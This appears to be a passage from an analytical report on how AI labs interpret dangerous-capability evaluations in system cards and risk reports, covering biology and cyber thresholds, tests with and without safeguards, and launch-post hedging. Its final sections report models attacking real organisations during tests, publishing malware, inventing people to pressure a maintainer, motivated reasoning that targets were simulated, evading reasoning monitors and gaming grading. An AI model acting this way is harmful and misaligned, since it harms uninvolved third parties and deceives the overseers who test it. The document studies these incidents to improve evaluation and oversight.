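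A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert-led trials that produced the clearest evidence. Experts supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

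These successes establish a lower bound on capability that is hard to dispute, but they cover one browser and one operating system, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-style challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI could have used those failures to argue that the model was still below Critical, but it gave more weight to the successes, so its holistic judgement was cautious in this case.

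Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Once it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that threshold, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September it believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released the model two days later. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

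### Ruling one threshold in and the next one out

The Opus 4 case suggests that a lab may treat its results as a lower bound on capability when it applies one threshold, and as evidence of safety when it rules out the next one. The biology chapter of the Astra system card is a good place to check for this pattern, because OpenAI used separate tests for High and Critical and published an indicative threshold for each.

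| What the test measures | Used to assess | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Fixing published laboratory procedures | High | 54% | 45.4% | No |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | High | 80% | 90.0% | Yes |
| Fixing unpublished laboratory procedures | High | 36.4% | 63.5% | Yes |
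| Predicting which altered viral shells will assemble | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | No |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Predicting which cells coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | No |

The four High scores count every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this so that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions won't look less able than it is, and it calls the result a conservative upper bound on performance. The adjustment matters most for the test of hands-on knowledge, where it raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90%. Without it, Astra would have crossed two of the four thresholds instead of three. For three of the four Critical tests, the table shows the better of two results, one from the main model and one from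 a version trained not to refuse.

OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution because of the three crossings, adding that laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion. It then wrote of the other tests that "none are above the Critical threshold, and we therefore conclude" that Astra doesn't need to be treated as Critical. Earlier in the chapter, OpenAI had warned that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. If all eight results are lower bounds, they establish only the two crossings that didn't depend on refusals, and the other six results are inconclusive.

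OpenAI argues that predicting the effect of a mutation in a well-studied protein is a narrower task than designing something new, so a model that does badly at the first is less likely to manage the second. This is reasonable, because designing something new requires the narrower skill. But the thresholds weaken the argument, because OpenAI says they are difficult to set for its three new tests. It based its preliminary figures on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for the test of viral evolution.

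The pattern holds for biology with one correction. OpenAI and Anthropic applied the lower threshold because they could no longer prove that the model fell short of it, rather than because a test had proved that the model reached it. Such doubt is much easier to establish than proof. The asymmetry is therefore greater than the original idea suggests, because doubt was enough to apply the lower threshold but did not stop either company from ruling out the higher one.

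Other verdicts follow this pattern less closely. In cybersecurity, Astra reached OpenAI's highest threshold, so there was no higher one to rule out. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI ruled out even the lower threshold, High, which a model reaches if it has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, many of which had taken staff hours or days to fix, but this was still below the test's indicative threshold.

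Eleven weeks later, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI determined that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did meet the High threshold for self-improvement. It was the first model with that designation that OpenAI had released publicly. A smaller model released alongside it, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not meet the threshold.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, which implies that the model was below Critical. The 2025 framework gives two signs of Critical. One is that a model sustains five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months. No test before release can show this directly, because OpenAI would have to measure the speed of its own research after the model had been at work for months. The other sign, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning.

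In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the two models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". Mowshowitz worries less about the scores than about evaluation awareness, which OpenAI reported was more evident in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Why labs accept the asymmetry, and what critics want instead

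Taking precautions lets a lab act before it has results from slower studies. A laboratory study with human participants can take longer than the gap between two releases, and OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. Acting early also gives staff a chance to find faults in new safeguards while the model may not yet be dangerous.

Zach Stein-Perlman objects to this in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that tests do give a lower bound, "but the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The remedy is to add a safety buffer to the score before comparing it with the threshold. The buffer is a conservative estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation or better tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework included no such buffer. Its later governance framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives precautionary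 designation as an example, but it doesn't specify their size.

A 15% buffer would have changed the result on one of the four Critical biology tests. It would have raised Astra's score on viral shells from 0.528 to 0.607, just over the threshold, and left the other three scores well short. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to decide how to interpret a crossing on one test out of four, and readers could have judged its decision. Because OpenAI published no buffer, readers can't tell whether it thought a 15% improvement was implausible or didn't consider it.

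Adding a buffer doesn't make a vague threshold precise. Stein-Perlman points out that the High level in biology doesn't specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them, so two careful reviewers could agree on every score, add the same buffer and still reach different verdicts.

The consequences of being wrong also affect how much proof a lab should want. If a set of protections costs C and would prevent harm of size H from a dangerous model, the protections are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than C/H. Suppose the first level of protections costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm. The lab should apply them if the chance of danger is above 1%, so "we cannot rule it out" is often reason enough. Suppose the harm at the next level is $50 billion, but the precaution is a long pause costing $2.5 billion.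 The threshold is then 5%. A lab reasoning this way would tolerate a greater chance of error about the more dangerous level, because the precaution costs 50 times as much but prevents only ten times as much harm.

The company pays for the pause while other people would suffer most of the harm, so its own break-even point may be higher still. This gives labs a motive to take precautions when they cost little and to express confidence in a model's safety when precautions would be expensive. Astra is evidence against the most cynical version of that worry, because OpenAI volunteered that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its highest cyber threshold, and delayed the model as a result. But the model was already breaking into real software in OpenAI's tests. Applying a framework is harder when a model hasn't done anything like this in tests, and the verdict then depends on how much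 ability the lab assumes its testers missed.

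## What do published reports claim, and do their results support it?

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about the labs' safety practices. In 2025 he read the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the scores mostly did not support the companies' verdicts. Many scores were high, and the companies usually failed to explain why a model with high scores was still safe, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

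### The missing step in the reports of 2025

OpenAI placed its reasoning model o3 below the High threshold in biology and published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one test as "reaching saturation", meaning that models score so well that the test hardly distinguishes between them. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats, but it did not explain what kept o3 below the threshold or what score would have put it above.

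OpenAI may have been right despite these scores. A model can know as much as a virologist and still be unable to coach a novice through months of laboratory work, and OpenAI could have made that argument. But the four tests would then be little evidence for its conclusion, since o3 would have done well on them whether or not it was dangerous.

Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. This claim concerns a long practical process, but the only scores Google reported for it came from six multiple-choice tests. Google also mentioned open-ended red-teaming but gave no results. It included no human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was less capable than an expert, or safe even if it was more capable.

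Anthropic claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the weapons threshold. It published many scores, often with a threshold for the individual test, but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. Stein-Perlman called two of the test thresholds absurd, one for an experiment on how much the model helped people and the other for a set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this proves little because Anthropic could not say how far above or below the weapons threshold Opus 4 was. Three months earlier, Anthropic had stopped treating the biology test LAB-Bench as a valid way to rule out danger. It now reported that its models were below the test's threshold and did not repeat that warning.

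The cybersecurity claims had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, yet Deep Research, its research agent, solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI never defined "sufficiently". It had stronger evidence from realistic network scenarios, which the models failed to complete unless testers gave them the solver code, but it again did not say what result would have worried it.

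Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. For three larger simulated networks, it said only that Opus 4 generally did better than 3.7 Sonnet on all of them. Since 3.7 Sonnet had already got through two of the three, Opus 4 must have done well, but readers could not tell how well, or why Anthropic still ruled out a catastrophic level of ability. Stein-Perlman was least critical of Google's cybersecurity results, which were low enough to suggest that Google's conclusion was right, though Google did not say what score would have changed it.

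One reader of the review defended the high thresholds, arguing that tests of that period did not require long memory or learning on the job, so a model could score well and still be of little practical use. This is plausible, but it would make the tests a poor guide to danger in general, so low scores would be less reassuring too.

Stein-Perlman mainly asked each company to publish its results, explain how it interprets them, and state what would change its mind, which would take little effort. Some developers fell further short of this than the three leading labs. Meta reported testing its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but released no results, and Amazon reported a small amount of red-teaming on its Nova models, also without releasing results.

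The labs have closed some of the gaps since the review. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated a new model from the same family as o3 as High in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give the kind of help the threshold describes. It did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5. OpenAI therefore no longer had to explain how a model could beat experts and stay below High. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it was publishing an indicative threshold for each of its main biology tests, so readers could at least see which scores would have mattered.

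Google was slower than Anthropic to publish a long safety report. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150-page report on that model with Google's brief one on Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google repeatedly described a test as informative but withheld the result. Anthropic also did this in several places. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks runs to about ten pages, with sections on how an attack might unfold, outside testing, and whether the model might recognise a test or deliberately underperform.

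### Which version of the model produced the score?

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether six developers' public safety reports included tests of the model without its safeguards, with them, or both. Only OpenAI's report on o1 gave both in useful detail.

| Developer | Models | What the developer reported |
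|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Scores with and without safeguards, and a description of the methods |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Tests of a "low-refusal" version only, with no figure for how often it refused |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | Tests with safeguards only; refusals had increased, but Google gave no rate |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, with no indication of which version it had tested |
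| Alibaba | Qwen-2 | A brief test with safeguards |
| DeepSeek | V3 | No safety tests |

Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's institute, had mostly tested the versions with safeguards, possibly because they could not get the versions without them. The survey covers only what developers made public, so it can't show what they tested in private. Its sample of six developers in early 2025 is also too small to support a general rate.

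If a lab tests only the version it releases and writes that "the model" scored 5%, readers will take this as a measure of what the model knows, when it may only show that the model refused to answer. The safeguards may also be easy to remove. When Google reported its tests of Gemini 1.5, its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked, and Bowen and colleagues considered it trivial to remove the refusals that way. For this reason, and because new jailbreaks keep appearing, they treat a test with safeguards as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

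SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of the same underlying model, which OpenAI supplied with different safeguards. SecureBio is an outside group that tests models for biological risk, and one of its tests measured whether the model could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%. All three versions with full production safeguards refused every request, so a tester who had only those versions and counted refusals as failures would have recorded a zero.

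SecureBio also tested a version with the biology filters switched off, to see whether the model's training alone would make it refuse. It refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio regarded this as a partial protection, since a user could apply the same methods to the dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The filters would have hidden the problem from a tester who saw only the production versions.

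The way testers count refusals can matter as much as the choice of version. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 40 and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. If refusals count as failures, it scores 30%. If the testers leave them out, as SecureBio does for its knowledge tests, it scores 50%. If refusals count as correct answers, as they did when OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra on its High biology tests, it scores 70%. Had the model answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 70%. SecureBio says its figures cover only the questions the model answered and don't measure the help available to ordinary users. Without that note, a reader could take GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on a virology test, against 21.6% for experts, as a measure of the help the public can get from it.

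To show why both versions matter, Bowen and colleagues ran a small study on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, at 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests and o1 with 10–15%, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would not have shown.

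With 39 requests, the 95% margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show a gap between GPT-4o and the other models, but not to support finer comparisons. The results also depended heavily on the threshold for dangerous knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, calls the 60% threshold they used arbitrary, and all four models would have passed at 80%.

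Bowen and colleagues also used the reasoning they warn about. They called the multiple-choice scores a lower bound on what the models could do without safeguards. Yet from scores of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, they suggested that those models "may be safe even as open-weight models", meaning models that anyone could download and alter. A lower bound cannot support that suggestion, because the models' true capability could be higher. The researchers did caution that the study was an illustration and not a safety assessment.

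One objection to their proposal is that a lab needs only one good argument. If the model without safeguards can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate doesn't matter, and if the safeguards are reliable, the underlying ability matters less. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second test helps a lab prepare for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. A simpler reply is that labs rarely have one argument strong enough to rely on alone. One drawback of the proposal is that a version that never refuses is dangerous to keep, and a lab that makes one just for testing must also protect it from theft.

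By late 2026, tests of models without safeguards had become more common in these reports. SecureBio had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards before the model's release, and Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign.

### Four kinds of sentence in the reports of late 2026

The wording of a report often shows how much evidence a claim needs. The table sorts sentences from the summary of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 system card (September), from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card as Mowshowitz quotes it (November), and from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). The Gemini entries are paraphrases.

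| Group | Rule for sorting | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | It reports something the model did or can do | In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was "better at evading" monitoring of its written reasoning than GPT-6 Astra was; Gemini 4 Argon in rare cases tried to game its grading during training |
| Absence of finding | It reports that testers looked for something and did not see it | On Opus 5.5: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities"; Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it |
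| Argued upper bound | It states a limit on what the model can do | On Opus 5.5: "These failure modes limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise"; GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for self-improvement |
| Overall judgement | It states how much risk there is, using more than test scores | On Opus 5.5: "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" |

This is a hand-picked sample, so it cannot show how often labs use each kind of sentence, or which lab is the most careful.

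Claims that present test results as a lower bound on capability need the least support beyond the tests themselves. If GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, it can do so, and further testing could only show that it does so more often or in more settings.

What a failure to find something shows depends largely on how hard the testers looked. Meta's sentence on Llama 3.1, "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", has the same form as Anthropic's sentence on novel offensive capabilities in Opus 5.5, but Meta published nothing on weapons testing to support it. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat its strongest earlier models on every cyber test in the card. Because the model's known capabilities are already strong, the sentence about novel ones matters more, but it holds only as far as the tests could have revealed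 them. Anthropic also had "not found evidence" of a jailbreak of critical severity, but it rightly set its filters to block more than usual, since not finding one doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic argues in three steps that Opus 5.5 falls short of the higher biology threshold, CB-2. First, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Second, Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. Third, those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace the scarce experts that someone designing a novel weapon would need. This argument improves on the unexplained verdict on Sonnet 4 because critics can challenge each step, for example by showing that better tools remove a weakness. If both models showed the same weakness on the same tests, the tests might also be partly at fault.

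The "low" rating in the last row does not come from a test score. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low because it had become less certain. In the summary for Opus 5.5, it repeated the rating and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasoning.

Many sentences in these reports fit none of the four groups, because they compare the model with an older one. Anthropic described the Opus 5.5 safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1, and OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Readers can learn from such comparisons whether things have got worse, but not whether the older model was safe. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so that even an equal score means a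 lab is losing ground.

### Reading one passage closely

Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reading safety tests the way scientists read one another's papers. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks of any result what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

Batalis gives the example of an experiment in which cells contain less of a certain protein after receiving a drug. The researchers might conclude that the drug stops cells from making the protein, but they measured only the amount, and the cells may instead be breaking it down faster. Batalis notes that in AI testing, spotting errors planted in published laboratory procedures is not direct evidence that a model can help someone whose own experiment has failed. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold for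 fixing published procedures, but that does not directly show it would be useless to such a person.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a passage from near the end of the system card's biology chapter that is a good test case for these questions. In it, OpenAI describes a pilot exercise with two outside experts and quotes their finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "shows weakness in our tests" when asked to come up with biological threats. The experts add in the next sentence that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel ones.

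Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. OpenAI told them to keep their prompts minimal and open-ended, to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge who is just starting to look for ideas. The experts judged the answers themselves. In the passage, OpenAI does not give the number of prompts or say how an older model or a human scientist did on the same exercise. It withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That is a good reason, but it means readers cannot check the verdict.

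This supports the claim that, in those sessions, two well-qualified people using short prompts judged the model weak at coming up with new threats. The version tested had no safeguards, so refusals cannot explain the result, and in that respect the test is better than many in the 2025 survey. The experts qualify their first sentence with "in our tests", which keeps it close to this evidence, but their second describes what the model struggles to do in general. By the sorting rule, that second sentence is an argued upper bound rather than an absence of finding.

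One sentence follows from the other only if longer prompts and more persistence would not have helped, and the exercise was not designed to show that. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. An expert would write detailed prompts, reject bad ideas and build on good ones, so a session that imitates a beginner is weak evidence of what the model could do for an expert. The model might also have held back, since OpenAI reported signs of evaluation awareness in it.

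Further experiments could narrow the gap, as Batalis suggests for laboratory work. The same experts could spend a week with the model and prompt it as they would a colleague. Other experts could grade the model's ideas alongside those of graduate students, without knowing the source of each.

OpenAI does not appear to base its verdict on this pilot. It divides the biology chapter into tests used to assess High, tests used to assess Critical, and "Additional informational assessments", and the pilot comes at the end. In another test in the chapter, the model ran weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have "an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift" for that test, which makes clear that the result can't be counted as a pass.

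### Which hedges reach the launch post?

Few customers read a system card of a hundred pages or more. They are more likely to see its summary or the post announcing the model, so it matters whether these keep the qualifications in the body of the card.

METR's outside test of Opus 5.5 is described in METR's own account, the system card's summary, and the launch post. In its account, which is also included in the system card, METR (2026) wrote that its testing "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". It called the evaluation preliminary and based it mainly on five tasks and ten working days of access. In the card's summary, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and added: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." This is accurate, but "consistent with" is a weak claim, and the summary omits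 that METR's testing was not meant to check the threshold. In the opening of the launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says only that METR and another evaluator tested the model before release.

Anthropic also made a stronger claim in its launch post than in the card about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to the card's summary, Opus 5.5 "performed similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection test the card reported. In the launch post, Anthropic calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Both may be true if Opus 5.5 tied on some tests and did better on others, but the post doesn't mention the ties.

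Anthropic kept other hedges in the same paragraph of the launch post. It describes its broader alignment testing and adds that "it still has limits". It also ties its claim of record alignment scores to a named test, its automated behavioural audit, instead of calling Opus 5.5 the most aligned model outright. But the paragraph lists improvements and omits a result from the card's summary, which is that Opus 5.5, when run as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

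OpenAI put more of the bad news at the start of the GPT-6.2 system card. Its seven opening points include weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse, and a greater tendency for the models to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the models' alignment, gives OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens by promising "a new standard for professional work" and covers office documents, web design, coding and cybersecurity before safety, which comes just ahead of the prices.

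## Did Anthropic's claims change after its models broke into real systems?

Anthropic changed its public position on misalignment in two ways in the summer of 2026. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and it withdrew its first explanation of why its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests and gave a new one. The new explanation is the bigger change and is easier to trace to particular evidence.

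Labs often revise their documents, so new wording alone doesn't show that a lab has changed its mind. To tell whether it has, readers need two dated statements from the lab that differ on the same risk, along with the lab's evidence for the difference.

### What the models did

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each began with a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by the security company Irregular gave them access. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

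Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped.

In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is better evidence than the July search gave because the method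 detected known cases, but it may still miss incidents that look different from those four.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs.

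AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so a false statement that there was no internet probably doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did there. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable unless the model went beyond its task. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. However, Anthropic said the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

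By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the break-ins on two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls these problems motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, the company withdrew its July explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

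Anthropic reached its new view by reading the models' written reasoning more closely, replaying parts of the incidents and examining the models' internal activity. For the replays, it restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Given clearer evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but had not done so while trying to finish the task.

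The replays weakened a second reassurance. In July, Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real, and had given this as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, which shows that one run in which a model behaves well is not good evidence that it usually will.

Anthropic's language about the UK incident became harsher too. In its first statement, the company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By late October, it was calling the model's behaviour severe (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

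### What the UK institute found when it replayed the attack

Models working on long tasks periodically summarise their progress and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used these summaries to rerun AISI's incident safely. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator answered its commands. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the task's scope.

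After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 statements added. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have been reassured. Every model in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 showed the same gap between what it said and what it did, including two of the seven that were from OpenAI. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three Claude models.

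Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasoning was motivated. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

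AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them to see how common the behaviour was. Anthropic had built a similar test. The table compares four models tested on both.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
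| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin on both tests. For Mythos 5.1, their results differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The design of the test therefore heavily affects whether the problem looks nearly fixed or still worrying in the newer models.

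Neither set of results settles how the newer models would behave in real use. The newer Claude models may have done better in AISI's scenarios because they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. In Anthropic's scenarios, the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful in an environment they believed was real, so Anthropic's figures could overstate the danger.

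In AISI's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. But when it gave up, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's 0% is weaker evidence of good behaviour than Opus 5's 1%, because GPT-5.5 might have tried an easier attack.

One of Anthropic's clean results has better support. The company built a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested reproduced the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect a model that would carry out such an attack, which researchers have no way to confirm for most alignment tests.

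### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, two weeks after disclosing the first three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company now called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February.

| Date | Document | Rating of misalignment risk | Reason for the rating or change |
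|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First risk report | Very low | Starting point for the comparison |
| 14 August 2026 | Second risk report | Low | Recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media |
| 1 September 2026 | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low | Anthropic had become less certain |
| September 2026 | System card for Opus 5.5 | Low | The card referred readers to the August report |

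Anthropic's wording about the same risk changed, but the cause is less clear. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the higher risk assessment to the incidents. However, it dates their disclosure to June instead of July. It also places the increase under a second threat model, concerning smaller hazards, while the contents of the August report list misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first threat model. SC Media may still be right about the cause, but its article is weak evidence for it.

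The August report covers the period to 15 July, and Anthropic didn't begin its search for incidents until 23 July. But it then had about three weeks to take them into account before it published. Anthropic's stated reason, that it had become less certain, is compatible with SC Media's account, since finding a failure that your tests missed should make you less certain.

When Anthropic raised the rating in August, it had published only the milder July explanation of the incidents. The harsher explanation came 26 days after the report, yet the rating in both September system cards was "low". Anthropic may have anticipated the worse findings when it set the rating, but the word "low" doesn't show whether it did.

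### The argument behind the August rating

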